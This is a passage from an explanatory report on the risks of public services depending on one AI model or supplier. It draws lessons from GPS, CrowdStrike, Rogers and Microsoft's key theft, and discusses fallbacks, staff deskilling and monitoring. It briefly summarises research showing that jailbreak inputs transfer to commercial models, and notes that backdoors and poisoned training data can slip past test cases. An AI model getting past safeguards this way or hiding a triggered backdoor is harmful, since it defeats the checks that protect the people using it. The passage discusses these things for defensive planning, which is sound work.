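Suppose the algorithm ranks the best candidate first 50% of the time and second 18% of the time. If two firms share it, one of them will hire that person 68% of the time. Each firm's own staff rank the best candidate first only 45% of the time, but at least one of two independent teams will do so about 70% of the time (1 − 0.55²). Kleinberg and Raghavan show that both firms may still choose the algorithm, because each does better with it whatever the other does. Two ministries that use the same model to read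 the same intelligence could lose a second opinion in this way, even though each had sensibly picked the best model.

Models from different suppliers may still make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, including their answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a question with four options, two models picking at random among the three wrong answers would agree a third of the time.

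Models from the same company, or with the same basic design, shared more of their errors. But the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed. This is a problem for governments, which will tend to choose both their first and second models from the same short list of leading ones.

The study may overstate the problem somewhat. Answer keys contain mistakes, and two models that correctly answer a wrongly marked question would count as sharing an error. A multiple-choice test is also very different from summarising a claimant's file. But the result is plausible, because developers train these models on much of the same public text.

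The 60% figure matters most when one model checks another. Suppose a benefits office uses one model to make 100,000 assessments, 5,000 of them wrong, and a second model to repeat the work. The office sends every disagreement to a caseworker. If the second model is wrong 5% of the time, independently of the first, it will be wrong in 250 of those 5,000 cases. If it gives the same wrong answer in a third of those 250, about 83 errors go undetected. Now suppose the same files are hard for both models, so the second is wrong in 40% of the 5,000 cases (an invented figure) and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those. Then 1,200 errors go undetected. The second model still exposes 3,800 errors, so it is well worth using, but an office that assumed independence would expect only about 83 undetected errors.

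Prue suggests that governments combine the answers of several models for critical decisions. This would catch many errors that only one model makes. It would work worst on questions that mislead all the leading models, where their agreement would make officials more confident in a wrong answer.

Attackers can exploit the same similarity. In 2013 researchers found that an image altered to fool one recognition program often fooled others, including some trained on different pictures. Andy Zou, Zifan Wang and colleagues tested language models in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (2023), developing inputs on models that anyone could download and then trying them on commercial models whose inner workings they could not see. The inputs got past the safeguards on up to 66% of test requests to Google's PaLM 2, but only about 2% of those to Anthropic's Claude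 2.

Developers have long since replaced those models, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's defences. The gap between them is more useful because it shows that an attack that transfers easily to one model may fail almost completely on another. The choice of second supplier therefore matters. An office can test each candidate for the backup with attacks that work on its main model, and it should repeat the test when either developer releases a new version.

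### The case for one strong supplier

The best argument for concentration is that security takes skilled people, and there are not enough of them for every agency. A large supplier can employ specialists around the clock and use what it learns from an attack on one customer to protect the others. An agency that divides its budget between three suppliers has to check three contracts and manage three sets of passwords and permissions. If it does this badly, all three systems may be less secure than a single system would have been.

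Using more suppliers also gives thieves more places to steal from. If two companies each hold the office's case files, and each has a 1% chance of losing them to thieves in a given year, the chance that thieves get the files that year is almost 2%. The office can limit this added risk, and still make the service harder to stop, by giving the second supplier only the files it needs for urgent work.

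Concentration also makes fixes faster. In early 2021 hackers exploited flaws in Exchange Server, Microsoft email software that organisations run on their own machines. Microsoft released fixes on 2 March, but each organisation had to install them. In April the US Justice Department announced that a court had allowed the FBI to remove the hackers' tools from hundreds of American computers whose owners had not removed them. The flaws did not affect Exchange Online, the version that Microsoft runs for its customers.

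A faulty change from a shared supplier can reach everyone who relies on it, as happened in Microsoft's outage of November 2026. The supplier can limit this risk by installing changes on a few machines first, but it may want to move faster when a change fixes a flaw that attackers are already using.

### The stolen Microsoft key

Two years after the attacks on Exchange Server, hackers got into Exchange Online. The US Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts, examined the breach in its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The case is a good test of the argument for concentration because Microsoft was about as large and experienced as a supplier can be.

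When someone logs in to a Microsoft account, the company issues a digital pass, called a token, and signs it with a secret key. The mail system checks the signature before letting the holder in. A group that the Board linked to the Chinese government had obtained one of these keys, so it could forge tokens without knowing anyone's password. The key was meant only for consumer accounts, but a second flaw let the forged tokens also open the mailboxes of companies and government departments.

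The hackers read the email of 22 organisations and more than 500 people, including the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and the ambassador to China, Nicholas Burns. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Board concluded that the key and the flaw together gave access to essentially any Exchange Online account.

Microsoft's size had not given it better defences. The Board found that the intrusion was preventable and called the company's security culture "inadequate". Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and should have retired it years before the theft came to light. It used to replace such keys by hand, but stopped in 2021 after a replacement contributed to a major outage. It had not yet built an automatic system to take over, so the old key still worked when the hackers used it. At the time of the report, Microsoft still did not know how they had got it.

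The argument that a shared supplier can make repairs faster held up better. Microsoft had blocked the key by early July 2023, less than three weeks after it learned of the intrusion, and customers did not have to install anything. If every department had run its own mail server with the same weakness, some servers would probably have remained vulnerable for months.

But Microsoft had not noticed the theft. The State Department reported it in June, having detected it because the department paid extra for detailed records of who had opened its mail and its staff had written their own rule for spotting unusual access. Many other customers did not have those records. After the intrusion, Microsoft agreed to give customers more of these records at no extra charge.

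The State Department discovered the break-in because it had its own records and people who looked at them, which cost far less than a second email supplier would have. Rival suppliers were useful for comparison. The Board showed that Microsoft handled keys poorly partly by pointing to safeguards that other large cloud companies had and Microsoft lacked. With only one supplier, customers would have found it much harder to tell that it was falling short.

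## What happened when other technologies concentrated dependence?

Societies depended on a few shared systems long before AI models, and some of those systems have failed badly. People usually adopted them for good reasons, such as lower costs or better service. In most cases, someone had pointed out the danger years before the failure.

### GPS and the backup that closed

The Global Positioning System (GPS) is a group of American military satellites that broadcast the time. A receiver picks up signals from at least four of them and works out its position from how long each signal took to arrive. Phone networks, banks and power grids also use the signals to synchronize their clocks.

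Civilians came to depend on GPS because it was accurate, free and available almost everywhere. President Reagan offered it to the world in 1983, after the Soviet Union shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course. Receivers later became cheap enough to put in almost anything. By the late 1990s, US officials planned to make GPS the country's only radio navigation system by 2010.

In 1997 a presidential commission warned that relying on GPS alone could create a "single point failure", according to the *Report on Positioning, Navigation, and Timing (PNT) Backup and Complementary Capabilities* (2020) by CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency. The commission's work led to the *Vulnerability Assessment of the Transportation Infrastructure Relying on the Global Positioning System* (2001) by the Volpe Center, a Transportation Department research centre. The study described two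 main ways to attack GPS users: jamming, which drowns out the signal with radio noise, and spoofing, which imitates the signal so that a receiver reports the wrong position or time. It also warned that GPS was becoming a utility that people might not notice they were using, because it was built into the clocks of other systems.

The Volpe Center thought the worst outcomes were very unlikely, and avoidable if critical users had a backup or a procedure for working without GPS. Since backups cost money, it wanted the transport industry to work out how much risk was acceptable for each use and who would pay to reduce it. It also advised the government to keep modernising Loran, a network of ground transmitters dating from the Second World War, until somebody had decided whether it should back up GPS. Loran was less accurate than GPS, but its signals were far stronger and therefore much harder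 to jam.

An improved version, eLoran, would have narrowed the gap in accuracy. But it faced what NIST calls a "chicken and egg" problem. Companies were reluctant to build receivers until the government committed to the system, and without receivers it was nearly impossible to show what the system could do. The government never made that commitment. According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Terminate Long Range Aids to Navigation (Loran-C) Signal* (2010), the Department of Homeland Security certified that GPS did not need Loran as a backup, and the closure began that February.

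| Year | What the US government did about a GPS backup |
|---|---|
| 2004 | The president orders the Transportation Department to develop and run one |
| 2010 | The Coast Guard starts to shut down Loran |
| 2018 | Congress passes a law requiring a ground-based backup for timing |
| 2020 | The Transportation Department tries out 11 technologies |
| 2024 | It awards about $7 million to nine companies for field tests |
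| 2026 | It receives a report on those tests in March |

In June 2026, House staff wrote that the United States "currently lacks a backup or alternative to GPS" (House Energy and Commerce Committee, *Subcommittee on Communications and Technology Hearing on June 4, 2026*, 2026).

GPS has had no system-wide outage since 1995, and the Federal Aviation Administration puts its availability at 99.9999%, or about 32 seconds of downtime a year, according to Inside GNSS's *Congress Weighs the State of U.S. PNT*. But a pilot near a jammer can lose the signal even when every satellite is working. An industry witness told the June hearing that commercial aviation had more than 55,000 reported cases of GPS interference in 2025, up 24% in a year. Most were abroad and near war zones, but in 2022 jamming from an unknown source closed a runway at Dallas–Fort Worth airport and disrupted about 40 miles of airspace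 for nearly two days.

### Why GPS still has no full backup

No single user gains enough from a national backup for GPS to pay for one. The RNT Foundation, which campaigns for a backup, quotes a company head who had spent 16 years looking for a business case: "GPS is too good and it's free." CISA saw no reason to expect users to adopt an alternative more widely unless it was cheap, did something GPS couldn't, or was subsidized or required by law. It recommended that users deal with short outages themselves. Two congressmen called some of its report's proposals "necessary but grossly insufficient" and asked the Department of Homeland Security to withdraw the report.

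Users also need different things from a backup. CISA found that a timing backup would be fairly simple to specify, but that positioning has too many different uses for one system to serve them all. The U.S. Department of Transportation similarly recommended combining several technologies, based on its 2020 demonstrations. That may well be right, but it gives the government more to choose, buy and maintain. Companies offering backups also compete with others for resources. One of them, NextNav, wants to rearrange radio frequencies that toll tags and home alarms use, and the industries that rely on those devices object.

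Some experts doubt that a full backup for GPS is worth the money. Mason, Bonomo and colleagues at the RAND Corporation make the best case for this view in *Analyzing a More Resilient National Positioning, Navigation, and Timing Capability*. They found that the cost of losing GPS was "surprisingly low" after accounting for how users would adapt and the other equipment many already have. They concluded that a government-funded backup was unwarranted, but that it was important to keep older methods such as plotting a course by hand. American aviation does this to some extent, having kept enough other navigation equipment to fly safely without GPS, though with fewer flights.

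A rough calculation shows why the disagreement is hard to settle. A 2019 estimate for the US government put the cost of losing GPS for 30 days at $1 billion a day. Suppose a backup costs $100 million a year (an invented figure) and would prevent half of that damage, or $15 billion. It is worth buying if the chance of such a loss is above about 0.7% a year. If the backup would prevent only a tenth of the damage because few people own receivers for it, the chance has to be above 3.3%. Nobody can say with confidence whether the real probability is above either threshold, and Mason and colleagues would start from a much lower cost for the outage.

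Their argument seems strongest for short, local disruptions. It is weaker for a long wartime attack, when everyone would need the older methods at once and many might have forgotten how to use them.

China, Russia, South Korea and Saudi Arabia still run Loran systems, according to Inside GNSS's *eLoran Surging as Protection for GNSS and Users* (2026). The UK government has set aside £71 million to begin a national eLoran programme. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology (2025) estimates that the contract to build and run the network will start in April 2027, so Britain has no working eLoran backup yet. The government plans to combine satellites, ground transmitters and time signals sent through optical fibre, because an attack on one is unlikely to affect the others. Many receivers already use European, Russian or Chinese satellites as well as American ones. This would help if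 the American satellites failed, but a jammer can often block all the satellite signals because they use neighbouring frequencies.

### The CrowdStrike update

Large organisations often install the same security program on every computer, so that one team can monitor them all and an intruder has no unprotected machine to start from. By 2024 many had chosen Falcon, made by the American company CrowdStrike. Falcon runs in the kernel, the innermost part of Windows, according to The Independent's *CrowdStrike reveals ‘root cause’ of global Microsoft meltdown*. From there it can detect attacks that an ordinary program might miss, but a fault in the kernel crashes the whole computer.

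In April 2010, an update caused McAfee's antivirus program to misidentify a Windows system file as a virus, and computers around the world began restarting repeatedly.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a small file describing new kinds of suspicious behaviour for Falcon to look for. This was routine, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). The company released new versions of Falcon in stages, but sent files like this one to all customers at once.

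The Hacker News (2024) reports that the crash happened because the file's format had 21 fields, but the program supplied only 20 values to compare with them. Earlier files had done no harm because their last field accepted anything, so the program never looked for the missing value. The new file required a specific value there. When the program tried to read a 21st item from a list of 20, it read memory outside the list and crashed Windows. CrowdStrike's checking tool had passed the file because it was built on the assumption that the program would supply all 21 values.

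CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. It could do little remotely for most of the others, because they crashed again each time they restarted, usually before they could download the correction. Somebody had to start each machine in a mode that loads only the basic parts of Windows and then delete the file. If the disk was encrypted, that person also needed a 48-digit recovery key, and some organisations kept their keys on servers that had crashed too.

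The update sent more than 8 million Windows computers into restart loops, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines. But the affected computers belonged to airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters, so the effects were much larger than that percentage suggests. Computers running Linux or macOS did not use the file and were not affected.

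CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reports that more than 97% of the company's Windows installations were online by 24 July, and about 99% by 29 July. These percentages include computers that never crashed, so they don't show how long repairs took at any one organisation.

How quickly an organisation recovered depended partly on how many machines it had and where they were. A television station with technicians in the building could be back on air the same morning. An organisation with 40,000 crashed machines and 200 technicians, each repairing 40 a day, would need five days. Virtual machines in a data centre were easier to repair, since an engineer could often fix their disks remotely.

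Recovery time also depended on the kind of work. A shop could serve customers as soon as its tills reopened, but an airline still had aircraft and crews in the wrong cities, and every cancelled flight put more of them out of place. Delta cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days and put its losses at about $500 million. Its crew-scheduling software could not keep up with the changes even after its computers were running again. Delta blames CrowdStrike, which points out that other US airlines hit by the same fault recovered sooner. CrowdStrike caused the crash, but Delta's own systems probably made the recovery longer. Hospitals could treat emergencies using paper records, but many had to postpone planned appointments and then work through the backlog.

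The insurance company Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft. CrowdStrike now releases these files in stages and gives customers more control over when they receive them. Microsoft has built a tool that lets some computers download a repair when they can't start properly, and it is working with security companies to move more of their software out of the kernel.

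### Rogers, Optus and calls for help

Rogers, one of Canada's three largest telephone companies, carried mobile calls, home internet and business traffic over a single core network, which cost less than running separate ones. Many companies do the same. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a study of the Rogers outage of 8 July 2022 for the Canadian regulator, calls this a design choice rather than a flaw. Interac, which handles Canada's debit card payments, also relied on Rogers.

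Rogers had some warning. In April 2021 a faulty software update had disrupted its mobile service nationwide for most of a day. Engineers throughout the industry also knew that a configuration mistake could overload routers, the machines that direct traffic, with information, and had standard protections against it.

In July 2022 Rogers was partway through a seven-stage upgrade. The company had rated the project high-risk, but after the first five stages went well, its risk-assessment software lowered the rating for the sixth to low. Staff therefore did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get senior managers' approval. At 4:43 a.m. they deleted a filter that limited how much routing information reached the core routers. The routers had no overload limit of their own, and within two minutes the core began to fail. More than 12 million customers lost service.

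Rogers engineers could not reach the failed routers remotely, because the network they used for repairs ran through the same core. The operations centre had no connection from another provider. Many staff could not call one another because their phones also used Rogers, so the company had to send rivals' SIM cards to its sites. Technicians travelled to the equipment to connect to it directly. Rogers had also made several other changes that night, so engineers did not know which one to reverse. They took about 14 hours to find the cause, and service did not fully return until about 7 a.m. the next day.

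A mobile phone that can't find its own network can usually make an emergency call through another. But Rogers's radio towers were still transmitting, so most phones stayed connected to them, and emergency calls failed because the network couldn't connect them. Some calls got through, on older parts of the network or from newer phones that switched to a rival. Rogers took nearly four hours to tell the companies that run the emergency call system about the outage.

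NetBlocks, which monitors internet outages, estimated that the Rogers outage cost Canada's economy C$142 million. Rogers gave its customers credits worth about C$150 million.

Under pressure from the government, Rogers and its main competitors signed a mutual-aid agreement in September 2022. They promised to carry one another's emergency calls, help one another during major outages and keep the public informed. Xona Partners advised Rogers to test emergency roaming with the towers working and the core down, the conditions in which it had failed in July. Without that test, the agreement might have failed in the same kind of outage that led to it. Rogers also built a separate network for repairs, gave its emergency teams phones from other companies, and decided to split its mobile and fixed-line cores. In *Telecom* (2024), the regulator, the CRTC, accepted that these measures had dealt with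 the cause.

Other companies did not necessarily learn from Rogers. In November 2023, sixteen months after the Rogers outage, a flood of routing information also took down Optus, an Australian telephone company. Its routers did have limits on how much information they would accept, and they disconnected themselves when the flood exceeded those limits. This protected the routers, but millions of customers still lost service.

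Optus then had a smaller but deadlier failure. On 18 September 2025, a mistake during a firewall upgrade stopped emergency calls in several parts of Australia for about 13 hours. Ordinary calls still worked, so Optus's alarms did not reveal the problem. Customers reported the fault to the company's call centre that day, but nobody there recognised how serious it was. Hundreds of emergency calls failed, and the authorities linked the outage to several deaths.

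### The corn blight of 1970

Seed companies produce hybrid corn by crossing two lines, and they have to stop one of them from pollinating itself. For decades they hired crews each summer to pull off the plants' tassels, which make the pollen. Breeders then found a genetic trait, known as Texas cytoplasm, that left plants without working pollen. It saved so much labour that seed companies bred it into most of their corn, and by 1970 about 85% of the American crop carried it.

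Farmers could still choose among many varieties, which differed in height, yield and ripening time. But most had the same trait, so planting several of them gave a farmer little protection against a disease that attacked plants with that trait.

Scientists in the Philippines had reported in 1961 that corn with this trait was unusually vulnerable to a fungal leaf disease. American breeders mostly attributed this to local conditions. In 1970 a new strain of the fungus spread north from the Gulf coast in warm, wet weather. It made a toxin that harmed plants with the trait. The average American yield fell from about 86 bushels an acre in 1969 to about 72. The country lost roughly 15% of its corn, worth about $1 billion at the time, and some southern farmers lost nearly everything.

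Although 85% of the crop was vulnerable, only 15% was lost, largely because the weather further north suited the fungus less well. The extent of a shared weakness shows how much could fail together, but the actual loss may be much smaller.

Recovery was fairly quick because the older kind of seed still existed. Seed companies grew more of it over the winter in warmer places and hired crews to pull tassels again. There was not enough for every field in 1971, but better weather helped, and the average yield rose to about 88 bushels per acre. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences then looked at other major crops and found most were also dangerously uniform.

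### How the electricity grid survives the loss of one part

Connecting power companies has mostly made electricity more reliable. Suppose the largest power station in each of five regions produces 1,000 megawatts. Without connections, each region must keep another 1,000 megawatts in reserve to cover the loss of that station, or 5,000 across all five. Connected regions can share a reserve of 1,000 megawatts, because the largest single loss is still 1,000 megawatts. This assumes that the lines between them can carry the extra power and that two large stations don't fail at once.

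Connections can also spread a failure. When a power line shuts down, its electricity immediately moves to other lines and may overload them, much as traffic did between Microsoft's servers. In November 1965, such a cascade left about 30 million people without power in the north-eastern United States and Canada.

Grid operators guard against single points of failure with a rule called N-1, where N is the number of components. The system must be able to lose any one power station, line or transformer and keep running within safe limits. Operators run computer simulations of each loss every few minutes. After a real failure, they usually have about half an hour to adjust the system so that it could survive another.

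The rule costs money even when nothing breaks. Suppose two lines, each able to carry 1,000 megawatts, bring cheap power to a city that uses 1,500. Without the rule, each line could carry 750. But if one failed, the other would have to carry all 1,500, so operators limit the two lines to 1,000 megawatts in total. The city gets the remaining 500 from a local plant. If local power costs $70 per megawatt-hour and distant power $30, the precaution costs $20,000 an hour. Some lines can carry an overload briefly, which reduces the cost. Customers pay for this, and for standby power stations, in their bills.

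The rule works only if operators know the state of the grid. On 14 August 2003, the alarm software at an Ohio power company failed without any sign of a fault. Power lines sagged into trees and shut down, and for more than an hour operators did not realise that the grid could no longer survive another loss. The blackout that followed cut off about 50 million people. Reliability rules that American companies had followed voluntarily became compulsory a few years later.

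N-1 also does not cover several failures that share a cause. In April 2025 a rapid rise in voltage made many power stations disconnect within seconds, and nearly all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Connections between grids can spread a blackout, but lines from France and Morocco shortened this one by helping to restart the Spanish grid.

### Which lessons carry over to AI?

The Rogers case may be the easiest to apply. Companies increasingly use AI to find faults in their own networks and data centres. If that AI runs in the data centre that has failed, or engineers can reach it only through the broken network, they lose it when they most need it to find the fault. The remedy is to keep a separate way to reach these systems, and staff who can use it without the AI.

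The mutual-aid agreement is harder to copy for AI. Phone companies can carry one another's emergency calls because phones follow common technical standards and the call does not depend on which company carries it, but AI models are not interchangeable. Automatic switching can also fail, as it did at Rogers, when the main service looks available but does not do its job. The same could happen with an AI model that responds promptly but gives wrong answers, and the Optus outage shows how long such a failure can last when the alarms check something else.

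CrowdStrike's mistake is a good argument for releasing a new model to a few users first, although a staged release catches a crash more easily than a small drop in the quality of a model's answers. AI providers can usually recover from a bad release more easily than CrowdStrike could, because most models run on the provider's own machines, and the provider can restore the old version without visiting customers. Models that run inside vehicles, drones or a hospital's own servers are more like Falcon. Rogers's risk rating is a related warning, because five successful changes were weak evidence that a different sixth one would be safe.

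The corn blight shows why a buyer should check which model each AI product runs on. Two assistants from different sellers may run on the same model, just as two varieties of corn carried the same trait. Switching is easier for an office with a second model ready, which can do it at any time of year, than for a farmer, who can't replant in August. But going back to the old method may be harder. Seed companies in 1970 could still return to the old seed and the old way of producing it, while an office that has cut staff may not be able to go back to working by hand.

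The experience with GPS suggests that repeated warnings may not produce a backup while the main system is cheap and works well. A government that wants a second AI model does not have to build one, because several companies already sell competing models. The danger with AI is more that an organisation will close an older way of working because the new one seems good enough, as happened with Loran. AI output is also harder to check. A ship's officer can compare a GPS position with a lighthouse in a few seconds, but a caseworker can only check a summary thoroughly by reading the file, which is the work the AI was supposed to save.

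The most practical test comes from the electricity grid. The operator of a service that relies on AI can ask whether it would keep running without each model, data centre and supplier, then check by switching each one off in an exercise. Grid companies can do this thoroughly because they have a list of their components and good simulations of how they affect one another, both of which AI customers often lack. Electricity also does the same job whichever power station it comes from, whereas a replacement AI model may give different answers.

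## What keeps a service running when its AI stops?

A benefits office that loses its AI needs a fallback for doing the same work, such as a different model, older software or people. A fallback that shares little with the failed AI survives more kinds of failure, but it usually handles less of the work. According to *The AI Resilience Gap*, "a fallback that is documented but not resourced is not a control". The paper describes a plan to go back to manual work as fictional if the people who could do that work have left or forgotten how.

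### Five fallbacks compared

The table starts with the fallback that has the most in common with the failed AI. The start times and costs are rough judgements that assume the office has already set up and tested the fallback.

| Fallback | Helps if | Fails if | Time to start | Cost of keeping it ready |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another model in the same cloud | One model is faulty or the developer retires it | The cloud, the login system or the office's account stops working | Seconds to minutes | Low: mostly testing |
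| Another supplier in another cloud | The first supplier has an outage or ends the contract | The two suppliers share a data centre, or a government restricts both | Seconds to minutes | Moderate: a second contract, security approval and repeated testing |
| A smaller model on the office's own machines | The internet connection, cloud or supplier fails | The building loses power, or the cases are too hard for the model | Minutes | Moderate to high: machines and people to run them |
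| Older rule-based software | Every language model is unavailable or under suspicion | A case doesn't fit the rules, or the rules are out of date | Minutes to hours | Moderate: somebody has to keep the rules current |
| People working by hand | All the AI fails | There are too many cases, or staff can't open the files | Hours, or months if the office has to hire | High: salaries and practice |

The cheapest backup is a second model in the same cloud. About 96% of the severe incidents in the Microsoft study by Ranganathan and colleagues affected only one endpoint, so customers with a second model could probably have kept working through many of them.

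The protection a second supplier adds depends on what it shares with the first. It also has to work when the first one fails. An office could send it 5% of its cases all year, so that expired passwords and badly adapted prompts show up while they affect only a few cases.

A model on the office's own machines keeps working if the supplier goes bankrupt or cuts the office off. A model with 30 billion parameters takes up about 30 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, which fits on a single high-end graphics card. If the model needs 30 seconds per case, one machine running day and night can process 2,880 cases a day. But it will make more mistakes than a leading model, so the office might use it only to sort the post and pick out dates and incomes. Developers often train small models partly on the answers of larger ones, so it may also repeat some of the larger models' errors.

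Rule-based software follows instructions that programmers wrote in full, such as "refuse the claim if savings exceed the limit". It can't understand a letter, so it can't follow instructions that an attacker has hidden in one. *The AI Resilience Gap* gives the example of a payments firm that replaces its rules for spotting suspicious transactions with a machine-learning model. Scrapping the rules would leave the firm with no fallback for a critical service, but if it keeps them, someone has to update them as criminals change their methods.

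People are the most flexible fallback and the slowest. They can handle cases nobody foresaw, but they still need light, telephones and the claimants' files. Staff can't work by hand if the only copy of those files is behind the failed login system. The paper also describes a firm whose AI assistant answers customers' questions, with a staffed call centre as backup. The assistant may work so well that managers cut the call centre until its staff could no longer cope if the assistant failed.

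### How long a backlog lasts

Suppose a benefits office receives 10,000 cases a day and handles them all with AI. Staff who normally do other work can handle 2,000 a day by hand. During a three-day outage the office falls behind by 8,000 cases a day, which leaves a backlog of 24,000. When the AI returns, the staff keep helping, so the office can handle 12,000 cases a day. Since 10,000 new ones still arrive, the backlog shrinks by only 2,000 a day and takes 12 more days to clear.

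If $a$ cases arrive each day, staff can handle $m$ of them by hand and the outage lasts $d$ days, the backlog $B$ and the days needed to clear it, $T$, are

$$B = d\,(a-m), \qquad T = \frac{B}{m}$$

| Cases a day staff can handle by hand | Backlog after three days | Days to clear it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | It never clears |
| 1,000 | 27,000 | 27 |
| 2,000 | 24,000 | 12 |
| 4,000 | 18,000 | 4.5 |
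| 6,000 | 12,000 | 2 |

Retained staff slow the growth of the backlog during an outage and help clear it afterward. Most of their value in this example comes after the outage, because doubling their capacity from 1,000 to 2,000 cases a day makes the backlog only 11% smaller but clears it in less than half the time. An office without these staff could buy extra AI capacity to catch up, but after a widespread outage many other customers would want the same scarce machines.

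The order in which staff take the cases also matters. If they take them in order of arrival, nobody waits more than about two and a half days, which is tolerable for most claimants but not for someone who has run out of food. Suppose 1,500 of the daily cases are urgent. Staff who can handle 2,000 cases a day can settle all the urgent ones on the day they arrive, and everyone else still waits less than three days. If staff can handle only 1,000 a day, some urgent cases have to wait. The office also needs a way to recognise urgent cases without the AI, such as a box on the claim form.

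All of this assumes that staff work at the planned speed. If lack of practice has slowed them from 2,000 cases a day to 1,600, clearing the backlog takes nearly 16 days instead of 12.

### Do people lose skills that AI takes over?

The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI at the end of 2021 to mark possible growths on the doctor's screen. After that, the date determined whether the AI was on or off, so the same doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others.

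The study compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before the AI arrived, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The drop was six percentage points, with a plausible range of 1.6 to 10.5. On days with AI, the rate was 25.3%, no better than the doctors' rate before they started using it.

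The drop has several other possible explanations. The centres did 1,382 colonoscopies in the second period, nearly twice as many as in the first, because Poland had suspended a screening programme and they took more patients from their waiting lists. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), says busier doctors may have been more tired or had less time. He also doubts that doctors averaging over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

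Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for patients' age and sex and still found the drop. But they acknowledge that part of it could be regression to the mean, since results fell most at the two centres that had done best beforehand, and unusually good results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

Later studies have not found the same loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues followed 13 doctors in Norway through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again (*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, 2026). They counted patients with at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 mm or more.

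| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The experienced doctors did about equally well throughout. The inexperienced ones did better with AI, but once they stopped using it, their performance returned to roughly its original level, after adjustment for differences between patients. They had not lost skill, but they had not learned much from the AI either. An office that trains new caseworkers with AI should perhaps not expect them to do as well during an outage.

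*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (2025), a three-year study at one Japanese centre, also found that detection without AI did not decline. But doctors may improve for other reasons over three years, which could hide a loss of skill.

Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results could both be right. When the study measured their unaided work, the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The loss in unaided performance may be a habit that fades once the AI is gone. If so, a short outage is the worst case, because it may end before staff have readjusted. The Norwegian doctors may also have had less to lose, since AI had never measurably helped the experienced ones.

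Aviation researchers have studied the problem for longer. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) describes a 1971 study of pilots who stopped flying for four months. They could still handle the controls fairly well, but had become much worse at remembering procedures, picturing the aircraft's position and recognising abnormal situations.

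Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with all the automatic controls off, but most still steered well by hand. They had more trouble navigating without the flight computer, and strayed from an assigned altitude in 5 of 32 attempts, by almost 4,700 feet on average. Pilots whose minds wandered more while the automation was flying tended to do worse at these mental tasks.

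Manual control skills can fade too. *Flying the Needles* (2016) tested 126 airline pilots on a landing approach flown by hand. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, flew less accurately than short-haul pilots, and recent practice predicted performance better than total experience did.

Deciding a benefit claim is much more like navigating a plane than steering it. A caseworker has to remember the rules, keep track of what is missing from the file and notice when something is odd. The aviation results therefore suggest that long service alone won't keep her ready to work without the AI, and that she will keep her skills better if she works through some claims herself than if she only approves the AI's answers. But casework is too different from flying or medicine for studies of pilots or doctors to show how large the effect would be.

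### Catching a model that gives wrong answers

All five fallbacks depend on someone deciding to use them. That decision is easy in an outage but harder when a corrupted model keeps producing output. A model can also get worse without an attack, for example when a new benefit brings in claims unlike any it has handled before.

One remedy is to mix old cases, whose correct answers the office already knows, into each day's work. Suppose the office draws 200 of these at random from a large collection, and the model normally gets 2% wrong, or four on an average day. The number varies by chance, so the office sets an alarm at ten.

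| Model's true error rate | Chance of an alarm on a given day | Average wait for an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 2% (normal) | 0.7% | 134 days (a false alarm) |
| 3% | 8% | 12 days |
| 6% | 77% | 1.3 days |

In an earlier example, corruption of about one percentage point went unnoticed for 120 working days. Here the office would notice a one-point rise after 12 days on average. With a lower alarm level, it would notice the rise sooner but get more false alarms.

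The test cases should reach the model by the same route as real ones, including the office's prompts and document search. They would still miss a backdoor if none of them contained its trigger. An independent check on live cases also helps. A caseworker could decide a random sample before seeing the AI's answer, and simple software could flag an income ten times higher than last year's. A second language model would be a less independent check, since leading models share many errors.

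When an alarm turns out to be real, the quickest repair may be to restore an earlier version of the model. An office that holds the weights can keep a copy of the old version, but one that rents the model can restore it only if the provider still offers it. *The AI Resilience Gap* warns that a model behind an external interface may change without notice. The office also has to restore the prompts and documents that went with the old version and remove any false summaries the faulty one filed. Restoring an earlier version won't help if an attacker poisoned training data that both versions learned from.

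Recording which version of the model worked on each case can narrow the review when errors are found. If the errors began with an update 12 working days ago, the office has 120,000 cases to review. Without that record, it might have to go back a year.

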